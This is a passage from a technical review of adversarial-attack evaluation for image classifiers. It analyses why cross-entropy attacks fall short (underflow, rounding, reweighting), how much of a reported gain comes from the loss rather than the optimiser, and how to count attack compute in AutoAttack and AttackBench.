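Underflow clearly explains the result in the last row. The gaps in that row exceed the double-precision limit, so 64-bit arithmetic would not have helped. Either rescaling the logits or skipping the softmax recovers nearly all the missing errors. In the first two rows, the gaps are far too small to cause underflow, yet MIFPE still improved on cross-entropy by 7.58 and 1.99 points, so underflow cannot explain those improvements.

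Yu and Xu attribute those gains to rounding error, which arises when the format cannot store a result exactly. They calculated the relative error of the gradient in half precision and found that it was smallest when the gap was near 1 and grew as the gap approached zero. They then ran attacks that held the rescaled gap at a fixed value T. On the TRADES model, these attacks were also strongest near T = 1.

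### The precision experiment

Yu and Xu repeated the fixed-gap attacks in half, single and double precision, and the attack's success depended on T in much the same way in all three. The main change was in the value of T at which underflow stopped the attack. Accuracy under ordinary PGD was also nearly the same in all three formats. If rounding errors caused the failures, more precise arithmetic should have prevented them, because rounding errors are about 8,000 times smaller in single precision than in half precision, and another 500 million times smaller in double precision.

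They conclude that higher precision is not a practical solution. The result also seems to undermine the rounding explanation itself. Making the error billions of times smaller did not change the outcome, so the error is unlikely to have caused it. A value of T near 1 must make the attack stronger for some other reason.

### Another reading: rescaling changes the weights

Rescaling the logits also changes how cross-entropy divides its effort among the wrong classes, and it would do so on a computer with perfect precision. With k for the third-placed class and m for the leading wrong one, as before, the relative weight of k is

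weight of k / weight of m = exp(−T × [z(m) − z(k)] / Δ)

When T is close to zero, all the wrong classes get nearly equal weight, and the attack wastes much of each step on classes that cannot become the top prediction. When T is large, almost all the weight goes to the leading wrong class, and the attack takes the same steps as it would with the margin loss until underflow stops it. A value near 1 lies between these extremes. These effects would produce the pattern that Yu and Xu observed, whatever the format. This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and Yu and Xu did not test it.

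The two-pixel example shows that this effect can determine whether an attack succeeds. In that example, the cross-entropy gradient for pixel b simplifies to 2p(2) − 6p(3), so the step moves in the successful direction only if class 2 is more than three times as probable as class 3. The original logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8 give a ratio of 2.0, and the attack fails. Because the gap between the two largest logits is 0.5, MIFPE doubles the logits, which raises the ratio to 4.1. The step for pixel b then reverses direction and produces the adversarial example. All of these numbers are well within the limits of any floating-point format.

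Rescaling the logits can even correct the attack's objective. Robey and colleagues give a three-class linear model with inputs a and b and logits −b, −a and a. The attack starts at (0, −1) with a 2-norm budget of 0.8, and the first class is correct. Within this budget, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it equals 0.970 and the model is still right. The model is wrong at (0.57, −0.43), but the loss there is only 0.920. If all the logits are multiplied by more than about 1.35, the point with the highest cross-entropy becomes an adversarial example.

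If the margin exceeds log K anywhere within the budget, cross-entropy at that point also exceeds log K, so the point where cross-entropy is highest must be misclassified. Multiplying the logits by s multiplies every margin by s but leaves log K unchanged, so the original margin needed to guarantee misclassification falls to (log K)/s. MIFPE changes its multiplier at every step, so the guarantee does not apply exactly, but a larger multiplier still brings cross-entropy closer to the margin loss.

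MIFPE's multiplier grows as the attack nears success, because the gap shrinks. Suppose the third-placed class is 0.7 behind the leading wrong class. The leading wrong class then gets four times as much weight as the third-placed class when the gap is 0.5, and about 1,100 times as much when the gap is 0.1. MIFPE therefore behaves like an automatic version of the staged attacks that begin with cross-entropy and finish with the margin loss.

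This also offers another explanation for a plot that Yu and Xu use as evidence that rounding causes the failures. For images on which cross-entropy fails and MIFPE succeeds, the correct class's lead under cross-entropy drops quickly to nearly zero and then stays just above it. They attribute this to rounding errors that grow near the boundary. But the same thing happens in the two-pixel example without any rounding, because the attack reaches a point where it can't bring either wrong class closer to the correct class without moving the other further away.

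Another of their experiments can be interpreted the same way. They deliberately used underflow to remove the lowest-ranked classes from the gradient, found that the attack grew stronger as more classes contributed, and concluded that discarding logits weakens an attack. But to include more classes, they had to scale down all the logits, which also changed the weights of the classes already included. A class that has only just escaped underflow has a weight near 10⁻⁴⁵, too small to affect a step by itself, so the change of scale is the more likely cause of the stronger attack.

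*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) also finds rescaling useful, and multiplies each network's logits by a single number before the attack. It explains the benefit by two things that can make a gradient vanish, a saturated error signal at the output and layers that transmit the signal poorly, rather than by rounding.

### T-MIFPE and the theory behind it

Yu and Xu chose T = 1 by experiment. Two years later, they and three colleagues published a theory of the best value of T in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Their new loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates T at each step.

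1. Let c = T/Δ be the multiplier. The part of the gradient that matters most is c × (1 − p(y)) × ∇[z(m) − z(y)], with p(y) computed from the rescaled logits.
2. Assume that rounding adds an error of at most a fixed size, about 10⁻⁷ in single precision.
3. The relative error is then smallest when c × (1 − p(y)) is largest, since the remaining factor does not depend on T.
4. Choose the T that maximises it.

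With two classes, the answer is always about 1.28. In the two-pixel example it is about 1.1, so T-MIFPE would take almost the same step as MIFPE.

The second step is doubtful. Floating-point formats keep a roughly constant number of significant digits, so the rounding error of a small number is also small. Multiplying a whole gradient by a constant barely changes its relative error unless the result underflows. Subtracting p(y) from 1 loses digits when p(y) is close to 1, which supports the theory for large gaps but does not explain a loss of precision when the gap is small.

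In practice, T-MIFPE was at best slightly stronger than MIFPE. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points more on any model, and by 0.02 and 0.08 points less on two ImageNet models. These results do not support the theory, but they are not strong evidence against it either, because the two losses often use nearly the same T.

### Which explanation fits which model

No published experiment seems to test rounding against reweighting directly. The closest is the ballot study, because with only one wrong class there are no weights to redistribute. If rounding alone did serious harm, cross-entropy should have done worse than the margin loss on those models even without underflow, but the two nearly always performed about equally well.

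| Kind of model | Most likely reason cross-entropy falls short |
|---|---|
| Two classes, moderate gaps | It does not: it matches the margin loss |
| Very large logits, such as neural level sets, distilled networks and the convolutional ballot models | Underflow at the softmax |
| Saturated hidden layers | Vanishing gradients inside the network, which a new loss at the output cannot repair |
| Many classes, small or moderate gaps, such as most adversarially trained image classifiers | Too much weight on wrong classes that cannot win |

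Some failures fit none of these rows. One CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, a method that aims to enlarge the distance to the decision boundary, kept 47.69% accuracy under cross-entropy. It kept 48.66% under the margin loss, which has a better goal, and 47.05% under T-MIFPE, which rescales the logits, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that resisted gradient attacks. Their gradients, checked on 500 images from each of three datasets, had no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the entries were below 0.01 in magnitude. In such cases the search probably gets stuck whichever loss it uses.

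An evaluator could sort most failures into these categories image by image. The evaluator would first rule out programming errors, such as returning the last point of a run even when an earlier point had fooled the model, which *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found in many attacks. Then, for each image on which cross-entropy fails and another attack succeeds, the evaluator can compare cross-entropy at the two attacks' end points. If it is higher at the failed point, cross-entropy was the wrong goal, and if it is lower, the search stopped short. In the second case, counting the zeros in the gradient would show whether underflow stopped the search.

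Two further runs would separate the effect of rounding from that of reweighting. The first compares MIFPE with plain cross-entropy on a two-class model with moderate gaps, where rescaling cannot redistribute any weight. MIFPE should win if the rounding explanation is right, and the two should tie if the reweighting explanation is right. This run would need no new training because Mahmood and colleagues have released their ballot classifiers. The second run uses a ten-class model and computes the ordinary cross-entropy gradient in double precision, without rescaling the logits. This removes nearly all the rounding error but keeps the original weights. If robust accuracy then falls to MIFPE's level, rounding was the cause.

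## How much of a reported gain comes from the loss

A paper that proposes a new attack usually reports a single gain for the whole attack. But the attack may change the step sizes, starting point or schedule as well as the loss, and any of these changes can increase the number of adversarial examples found. To measure the loss's contribution, an experimenter has to change only the loss.

### Four losses under two optimisers

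Xie and colleagues tested four losses with both plain PGD and APGD, using 100 steps each. The table gives average robust accuracy over their 29 models.

| Loss | PGD | APGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.17% | 56.99% | 0.18 |
| DLR | 55.59% | 55.46% | 0.13 |
| Margin | 55.29% | 55.20% | 0.09 |
| Probability margin | 54.54% | 54.46% | 0.08 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin lowered accuracy by 2.6 points under PGD and 2.5 under APGD. Replacing PGD with APGD lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points with either loss. On individual models, the two optimisers differed by more than 0.41 points in only two of 116 comparisons, and both may involve misprints.

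On the top CIFAR-10 model, PGD left 73.98% accuracy with cross-entropy and 71.76% with the probability margin, while APGD left 73.84% and 71.78%. A paper that compared only PGD on cross-entropy with APGD on the probability margin would report a gain of 2.20 points. If we change the loss first, it accounts for 2.22 points and the optimiser for −0.02. If we change the optimiser first, it accounts for 0.14 points and the loss for 2.06. The order matters because switching from PGD to APGD lowers this model's accuracy with cross-entropy but not with the probability margin. Either way, the loss accounts for nearly all of the gain, but we need all four results to know that.

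The optimiser mattered more in Croce and Hein's tests, though still less than the loss. Switching from PGD with momentum to APGD lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points with the margin loss and 2.0 points with DLR.

### The order of the losses depends on the model

The gain from changing the loss varies by model, even when the optimiser is fixed. On the most robust CIFAR-100 model in Xie and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced accuracy to 48.19% with cross-entropy and to 43.93% with DLR, a gain of more than four points. On the ImageNet transformer Swin-L, DLR was slightly weaker, reducing accuracy to 59.80%, compared with 59.47% for cross-entropy.

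Swin-L was one of eight ImageNet models, out of 11, on which DLR was weaker than cross-entropy under PGD. DLR was not weaker on any of the 18 CIFAR models. It still led by 0.4 points in the ImageNet average, but only because it led by 6.5 points on one model that mixes classifiers. Without that model, DLR was 0.2 points behind. Researchers who tested DLR only on CIFAR-100 would report a large improvement that might not appear on ImageNet.

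The probability margin was the strongest of the four losses on every model under both PGD and APGD, and no other loss had a stable rank.

### An optimiser that changes the ranking

Comparing PGD with APGD is a weak test of how much the optimiser matters, because both take signed steps. Xie and colleagues also tried Adam, the optimiser from Carlini and Wagner's attack, on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models. Their version keeps the perturbation within the budget by passing an unrestricted variable through tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by epsilon. The table gives average robust accuracy for six of the eight attacks they compared.

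| Attack | Signed steps | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| Margin | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Probability margin | 61.2% | 62.3% |
| Alternating losses | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| Margin decomposition | 60.7% | 64.4% |
| PMA | 60.5% | 64.6% |

The three single losses in the table became weaker with Adam but kept their order. PMA, the two-stage attack built on the probability margin, went from the strongest of the eight attacks to the second weakest. Its lead over cross-entropy fell from 2.9 points with signed steps to 0.2 with Adam. PMA was superior only with signed steps, although Xie and colleagues write that their loss, as used in PMA, remained superior in this experiment.

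PMA's decline is more likely to come from its step size than from switching losses. Switching can't be the whole reason, because the alternating attack also switches and was the strongest of all with Adam. With signed steps, PMA and margin decomposition start each stage with a step of twice the budget, which can carry a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. With Xie and colleagues' learning rate of 0.05, Adam moves a pixel by only about 5% of the budget per step, but the alternating attack doesn't depend on large steps.

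### Step sizes and restarts

When PMA switches to its second loss, its step size also jumps from nearly zero back to twice the perturbation budget. Any improvement after the switch could therefore come from the new loss, the larger steps or both. Xie and colleagues did not test resetting the step size without changing the loss.

Antoniou and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the step-size schedule's effect. Replacing the fixed step size in their three-stage attack with the schedule from GAMA or margin decomposition lowered average accuracy by at most 0.15 points, much less than the gain of about a point from switching losses.

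Dividing the same number of steps among more restarts can also change the result as much as a new loss does. When Xie and colleagues split PMA's 100 steps into five runs instead of one, robust accuracy rose by 0.23 to 0.46 points on all six models they tested. The shorter runs probably stopped too early, but the split also affected the loss, because PMA alternates between two first-stage losses with each restart.

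### The baseline's loss and SDM's lead

The same attack can look like a large or a small advance depending on the baseline. Liu and colleagues tested SDM in 2026 on ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an infinity-norm budget of 8/255. The table's margin attack is the one they label C&W, which in this norm behaves like PGD on the margin loss. The last column shows how much of SDM's lead over PGD this attack achieves.

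| Defence | PGD | APGD | Margin attack | SDM | Share of SDM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.55% | 57.28% | 56.28% | 58.79% | none |
| MART | 48.47% | 49.37% | 53.70% | 54.43% | 88% |
| HAT | 46.91% | 47.66% | 50.63% | 52.92% | 62% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 45.96% | 49.28% | 51.04% | 70% |

On HAT, SDM's success rate was 6.01 points higher than PGD's. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss, which dates from 2016, accounts for 3.72 of those points. The other 2.29 could come from SDM's stages, its use of probabilities instead of logits, or its starting point. Across all 24 models that Liu and colleagues tested in this norm, the margin attack's average lead over PGD was 64% of SDM's. The exception in the table is standard adversarial training, where the margin attack did slightly worse than PGD, so the change of loss explains none of SDM's lead.

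The 2026 paper does not name the loss that its APGD baseline used. The 2025 version tested APGD with both cross-entropy and DLR, and the difference was large. The next table gives its error rates for WideResNet-28-10 networks, again on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.15% | 49.61% | 52.86% | 53.30% |
| MART | 45.91% | 46.81% | 50.36% | 52.35% |
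| HAT | 46.47% | 47.04% | 47.08% | 47.94% |
| LOAT | 45.31% | 46.13% | 47.71% | 48.72% |

On TRADES, SDM leads APGD by 3.69 points if APGD uses cross-entropy and by 0.44 if it uses DLR.

The 2026 APGD baseline probably used cross-entropy. Its results were only 0.4 to 1.6 points above PGD's on all 24 models, much like those of the cross-entropy version in 2025. It also missed almost none of the images that PGD fooled (less than 0.03% of the dataset), whereas PGD and the margin attack, which use different losses, each fooled more than 1.5% of images that the other missed. Cross-entropy is also the default for APGD in the torchattacks library, but Liu and colleagues may have used other code, and only their own code can confirm which loss they used. If the baseline did use cross-entropy, SDM's average lead of four to five points over APGD is over a second cross-entropy attack.

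In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues also tested the optimiser by putting SDM inside APGD, and the error rates on these four defences rose by 0.16 to 0.34 points. The effect is again small, and some of it may come from extra computation.

The gain also depends on the trained network. Both versions tested WideResNet-28-10 with HAT on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget, but SDM's lead over PGD was 1.47 points in 2025 and 5.87 in 2026. SDM's success rate rose from 47.94% to 54.66% even though the later attack took half as many steps, so the two networks must have been trained differently.

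### A margin baseline that fails in the 2-norm

The 2-norm results seem to contradict this account of the margin loss. On the HAT network from the 2026 table, the attack labelled C&W succeeded on 45.77% of images, compared with 57.38% for PGD and 65.80% for SDM. C&W succeeded less often than PGD on all 24 models, by 0.9 to 22.3 percentage points, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Its results at larger budgets suggest that the search is at fault. Against standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, its success rate barely rose with the 2-norm budget, from 94.27% at 2.0 to 94.73% at 2.5 and 94.74% at 3.0, while PGD reached 99.99%. An attack that used the extra budget should have kept improving, as the infinity-norm attack with the same name did, reaching 99.25%. One possible explanation is that the 2-norm version keeps the original Carlini–Wagner distance penalty, which would limit the size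 of the change whatever the budget.

Comparisons that keep the optimiser fixed are also evidence against blaming the margin. In the 2025 tests with APGD in the 2-norm, DLR, a rescaled margin, had a higher success rate than cross-entropy on TRADES and MART, and was less than a point lower on HAT and LOAT. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also ran both losses under APGD in this norm, on two CIFAR-10 models, and DLR left accuracy 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than cross-entropy did. C&W is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what the loss contributes in the 2-norm. SDM's lead on HAT is 20 points over C&W, compared with 8.4 over PGD.

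### Auto Conjugate Gradient

A gain attributed to a new optimiser can also come from the loss. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). Ordinary gradient ascent follows the current gradient, which can make the search zigzag where the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. The conjugate gradient method reduces the zigzagging by combining the current gradient with the previous direction, using a weight that depends on how the gradient has changed. Yamamura and colleagues report that ACG found more adversarial examples than APGD on most models, in fewer iterations, and attribute this to a more diverse search.

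Guo and colleagues compared ACG on the margin loss with APGD on cross-entropy. ACG's success rate was 0.9 to 3.2 points higher on 12 CIFAR-10 models, but slightly lower on two of five ImageNet models. ACG also took 100 steps per run and APGD took 50, so the comparison changed the loss, the optimiser and the number of steps at once.

Xie and colleagues' tables allow a better comparison, with ACG results for seven CIFAR-10 models, although one row repeats another model's figures and is probably a copying error. On the other six, average accuracy was 68.54% under ACG, 68.56% under plain PGD on the margin loss and 71.12% under PGD on cross-entropy, all with 100 steps. ACG beat PGD on the margin loss by at most 0.13 points on any of the six. Xie and colleagues do not name ACG's loss, but if it was the margin, as in Guo and colleagues' tests, the conjugate gradient method added almost nothing on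 these models.

In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) present a later version that adjusts both the search direction and the step size. It was stronger than ACG, particularly on ImageNet models. They link the improvement to greater distance between successive points, which they found makes the model's outputs more diverse. Antoniou and colleagues found that this distance jumped whenever they switched losses, so larger steps might reproduce part of the benefit of switching.

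### Controls for crediting the loss

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks attacks into interchangeable parts, including the loss and an optional random restart, and recombines them into new attacks. This lets an experimenter replace one part at a time, as Al-Najjar and Jelasity did with the loss in APGD.

To credit a new loss with a gain, a comparison needs the following controls:

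1. Run the old and new losses under both the old and new optimisers, and publish all four results. If the loss helps much more under one optimiser than the other, report the two gains separately.
2. State the loss that every baseline uses, and include the strongest earlier losses as well as cross-entropy.
3. Use the same starting points, restarts and computing budget for every loss.
4. Choose the step size separately for each loss, with equal effort and on models outside the test. A step size tuned for the new loss may handicap the old one.
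5. For a staged attack, add a run that keeps one loss but follows the same step-size schedule, including any jump between stages.
6. Repeat the comparison on several datasets and on separately trained copies of each defence, and report the gain for each model. An average can hide a reversal, as it did for DLR on ImageNet.

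## How the cost of an attack should be counted

To compare two losses fairly, evaluators need to give both attacks the same amount of computation, so they need a unit to measure it in. Researchers count steps, restarts, passes through the network or hours, and the same attack can appear to use little computation in one of these units and a lot in another.

### What one step costs

The loss is computed from K numbers, while the forward and backward passes in each step involve millions of weights. The main extra work in SDM, Liu and colleagues' attack, is sorting the class probabilities. They estimate that the passes take 100,000 to a million times as much arithmetic as the sorting. They also timed single steps in milliseconds.

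| Network and data | Images per batch | PGD | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 7.30 | 8.36 | 8.15 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 12.24 | 11.69 | 13.33 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 32 | 92.21 | 80.10 | 95.02 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 128 | 376.79 | 356.02 | 385.50 |

When the times for both batch sizes are added together, an SDM step took 10% longer than a PGD step on CIFAR-10 and 2% longer on ImageNet. It took 7% longer than an APGD step on CIFAR-10 and 10% longer on ImageNet. (The paper gives 8% for APGD on ImageNet, which covers only the larger batch size.) Liu and colleagues attribute the extra time to creating and indexing arrays, which better code could reduce.

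Batch size affects an attack's running time more than the loss does. On CIFAR-10, PGD took 0.23 milliseconds per image per step in batches of 32 and 0.10 in batches of 128. Running times are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same hardware with the same batch size.

Xie and colleagues also found small differences in running time between losses. On the transformer Swin-B, eight 100-step attacks with different objectives took between 688 and 878 seconds. Cross-entropy took 766 seconds, longer than six of the other seven.

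### A budget for 10,000 images

Since calculating the loss takes little compute, the compute per image is roughly proportional to the number of steps times the number of restarts or targets. An evaluator can reduce the total by skipping images the model already gets wrong.

Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the first 100-step attack run leaves 6,000 of them correct. For simplicity, assume that later runs cause no further errors. The table compares four plans. A gradient evaluation is one forward and one backward pass, and a query is a forward pass alone.

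| Plan | Every run on every image | Skipping broken images | Total passes with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-step run | 1.0 million gradient evaluations | 0.9 million | 1.8 million |
| Five restarts | 5.0 million | 3.3 million | 6.6 million |
| Nine targets | 9.0 million | 5.7 million | 11.4 million |
| AutoAttack | 19.0 million, plus 50 million queries | 11.7 million, plus 30 million queries | 58.8 million |

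The total for AutoAttack includes an extra pass for each step of FAB, its minimum-distance attack.

The time saved depends on how robust the model is. If a share s of the correctly classified images survives, nine runs take 1 + 8s times as long as one. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's timings fit this rule to within 9% on the eight models they attacked with single untargeted runs. On a TinyImageNet model with s = 0.48, the nine-target attack took 5.1 times as long as one run, and the rule gives 4.8. On a CIFAR-10 model with s = 0.88, it took 8.1 times as long, and the rule gives 8.0.

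Robust models take the most computation to test. Scionis and colleagues counted the passes that AutoAttack used under the infinity-norm. It averaged 192 per image for a model with no robust accuracy and 6,691 for one with 67.8%. The count of 192 is close to that of a full 100-step run, although the attack probably succeeds on this model within a few steps. AutoAttack therefore seems to finish each run even after it has succeeded on an image, and to skip that image only in later runs.

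### Where the figure of 4,900 steps comes from

Xie and colleagues write that AutoAttack requires 4,900 steps, but they don't break the number down, and it doesn't match the published settings. APGD on cross-entropy takes 100 steps, and targeted APGD and targeted FAB take 900 each, for a total of 1,900 gradient steps. Adding Square Attack's 5,000 queries gives 6,900.

The 4,900 may be the number of ordinary two-pass steps that would use about as many passes as AutoAttack, rounded up. On an image that survives every attack, the two APGD attacks use 200 and 1,800 passes and Square Attack uses 5,000. FAB probably adds 2,700, at three passes per step, since *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found FAB code that makes two backward passes per step instead of one. The total is then 9,700 passes, or 4,850 two-pass steps.

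The total of 9,700 is inferred, but it agrees with Scionis and colleagues' counts. A surviving image should need 9,500 more passes than one broken in the first run, and the difference between their two models implies about 9,600.

### How Square Attack spends its queries

Square Attack accounts for about half of AutoAttack's passes in the worked budget. It uses one query to test each random change and keeps the change only if the margin loss is higher than the best so far. It stops when the margin becomes positive or the queries run out.

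The attack uses the loss only to compare two images, so only the order of its values matters. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would not change the result of any comparison. Cross-entropy would be a worse choice for a very confident model, because the loss would round to exactly zero for many images and the attack could not rank them.

A query provides much less information than a gradient evaluation. For a CIFAR image, one forward and one backward pass give the slope of the loss for all 3,072 pixel values, while measuring the same slopes by changing one value at a time would take 3,073 queries. A total such as 6,900 "iterations" therefore measures neither the computing time nor the strength of the search. A paper should report gradient evaluations and queries separately, and state whether the attack skips images the network already misclassifies.

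### Measured running times

Three comparisons show how much time a strong single attack can save. The figures are robust accuracy and running time.

| Model | Single attack | More expensive attack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 (Al-Najjar and Jelasity) | Variant A+: 67.44% in 275 seconds | APGD with nine targets: 67.29% in 1,938 seconds |
| Swin-B, 10,000 web images (Xie and colleagues) | PMA: 16.64% in 718 seconds | AutoAttack: 16.54% in 22,328 seconds |
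| Swin-L, ImageNet (Liu and colleagues) | SDM, 100 steps: 29.69% in 3.12 hours | AutoAttack: 29.48% in 111.92 hours |

The 0.15-point difference in the first row is 15 of the 10,000 test images. Variant A+, which switches from cross-entropy to DLR, broke 2,500 images at about 0.11 seconds each. The nine-target attack broke 15 more in an extra 1,663 seconds, so each additional image took about 111 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long.

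An untargeted attack takes little compute only if the evaluator runs it once or twice. Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attacks five restarts on the last four of their 12 models, and the speed advantage was smaller there. The nine-target attack took only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as variant A+. On one of these models, A+ left 65.89% accuracy after 6,340 seconds, while the nine-target attack left 65.82% after 11,163 seconds.

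Running the faster attack first adds less than its full running time to the total, because the slower attack then has fewer images left to process. On the model in the first row, variant A+ followed by the nine-target attack took 2,080 seconds, and accuracy fell to 67.25%. The combination took 141 seconds longer than the nine-target attack alone, which is about half the time A+ takes by itself.

In the second row, PMA, Xie and colleagues' two-stage attack on the probability margin, took 3% of AutoAttack's time. This ratio is hard to explain by counting passes. On a model with only 17% robust accuracy, AutoAttack should skip most images after the first run and need about nine times as many passes as a full 100-step attack, yet it took 31 times as long as PMA. PMA's code may have stopped working on each image as soon as the attack on it succeeded.

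SDM took 2.8% of AutoAttack's time in the third row. In their CIFAR tests, Liu and colleagues report that it needed 15% to 20% of AutoAttack's computation, mainly because they ran SDM for 500 steps instead of 100. A percentage of AutoAttack's computation is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of steps and the model's robust accuracy.

A combination of attacks that uses a moderate amount of compute may offer the best trade-off between speed and strength on ordinary adversarially trained models. Xie and colleagues ran PMA and then APGD with nine targets, for a total of 1,000 gradient steps per surviving image. The pair took 25% of AutoAttack's time and reduced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did on all 29 models. But both attacks rely on gradients, so they cannot replace Square Attack against a defence with misleading gradients.

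### How SDM improves with more steps

Liu and colleagues also compared attacks at seven budgets from 10 to 1,000 steps, on a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. SDM had the highest success rate at every budget. The table gives its success rate on that network at four of these budgets, along with averages over eight networks, four for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100.

| Total steps | SDM on the ResNet-34 | SDM, average of eight networks |
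|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.87% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 58.34% | 68.6% |
| 50 | 58.65% | 68.7% |
| 500 | 58.79% | 68.8% |

SDM levels off between 20 and 50 steps. Going from 10 to 20 steps gained 1.4 points on average, while going from 50 to 500 gained less than 0.1. On one network, the 500-step attack succeeded on slightly fewer images than the 50-step attack. This can happen because the two settings divide their steps differently, so the longer attack isn't a continuation of the shorter one.

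SDM's average success rate with 10 steps matches that of the attack labelled C&W with 500 steps. C&W may have reached its final success rate long before step 500, so we can't conclude that SDM is 50 times as efficient. A fair estimate would compare the number of steps each attack needs to reach the same rate.

APGD rose most steeply in the comparison and levelled off only after 500 steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that it performs poorly when computation is limited, but their use of restarts probably explains much of the poor performance. They split every total of up to 100 steps among five restarts, so each run had two steps when the total was 10 and four when it was 20. APGD adjusts its step size by checking its progress during a run, which it can hardly do in two steps. A single run of 10 or 20 steps would have been a better test.

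### Equal budgets in AttackBench

AttackBench is a benchmark that gives every attack the same budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six public libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments, but the numbers for the two datasets add up to 650.

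The benchmark enforces the limit without changing the attack's code. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack has used all the passes allowed for an image, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but can't make progress. The wrapper also stores the best adversarial image found so far, so attacks that return their last point instead of their best one aren't penalized for it.

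The score, called optimality, covers all perturbation budgets at once. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any attack found. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which is the best available estimate of the true curve. Let A* be the area under this curve, A the area under the curve of the attack being scored, c the clean accuracy and ε₀ the size at which the best curve reaches zero. Then

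optimality = (c × ε₀ − A) / (c × ε₀ − A*)

For example, if c is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, A* is 3 and A is 3.6, the optimality is 5.4/6, or 90%. An attack scores 100% only if it matches the best known result at every perturbation size. The score is relative to the attacks tested, so adding a stronger one can lower the others' scores.

Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as APGD, need a search to find the smallest budget at which they succeed. Cinà and colleagues divided the passes among ten trials, which left about 100 steps for each. Even so, the targeted version of APGD had the highest score under the infinity-norm on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet.

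Implementations of the same attack often gave very different results:

- On CIFAR-10 under the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library about 26%. ART uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it exhausted the passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets.
- Some code for FAB and for the Carlini–Wagner attack computes the gradients of two logits separately. Each step then needs two backward passes, although the gradient of their difference needs only one.
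- On ImageNet under the infinity-norm, APGD scored 39.1% with the original code and 97.0% with the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR. The loss alone is unlikely to explain such a gap, since Xie and colleagues found differences of less than two points between these losses under APGD on ten of 11 ImageNet models.

An attack can use fewer passes than another and still take longer. On CIFAR-10 under the infinity-norm, the original APGD code used about 1,530 passes and took 712 seconds, while AdvLib's PGD used 1,990 passes and took 282 seconds. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, both took 10.0 seconds, so the difference seems to come from how the code handles batches. Passes are the better unit for comparing algorithms, though seconds are useful for planning an evaluation with particular software.

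In 2026 Scionis and colleagues built on this score. They object that AttackBench judges each attack alone and gives every attack the same number of passes, although some gain almost nothing after 100 or 200. They instead divide a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among several attacks. On 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks, raising the total from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered infinity-norm robust accuracy by 0.1 points on average and never by more than 0.6. These totals exclude the passes used to choose the attacks, a step that required running every candidate on 17 other models.

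### When a cheap attack is enough

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch, so the attack must take little compute. The defences that Liu and colleagues tested all trained with 10-step PGD. With 50,000 training images, ten attack steps and one weight update, an epoch takes about 1.1 million passes. The AutoAttack evaluation in the worked budget would take as many passes as 53 such epochs, so a developer could not run it after every epoch. The training attack also only has to produce useful examples, not find every weakness.

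The amount of computation needed to choose between two models depends on how far apart their robust accuracies are. More computation can only lower a model's measured robust accuracy, so Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new model with 4,000 passes first. If it already does worse than the established model did under 12,000, the developer can reject it and save two thirds of the computation. The new model would also do worse under 12,000 passes, though a stronger attack might lower the established model's figure too. If the new model does better under 4,000 passes, the developer has to continue the test.

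A developer who compares versions of one model using an attack that takes little compute can also choose badly. If some versions have misleading gradients, they will score well against the attack for that reason, and the developer will tend to pick them.

The compute an evaluation needs also depends on the number of images. With a robust accuracy near 60%, the standard error from sampling is about 0.5 points for 10,000 randomly chosen images and about 1.5 points for 1,000. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs on images in general may learn more from additional images than from an attack that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues took this approach when they tested five models on a million web images. At the speed they measured on Swin-B, a million images take about 20 hours per model with PMA and about 26 days with AutoAttack.

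A published claim of robustness needs the test that uses more compute. The evaluator runs it once, on the final model, so it takes little compute compared with developing the defence. The small average benefit of the extra attacks doesn't justify skipping them, because a new defence could be one of the few on which the lower-compute attack fails badly.

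## What disagreement between attacks says about robustness figures

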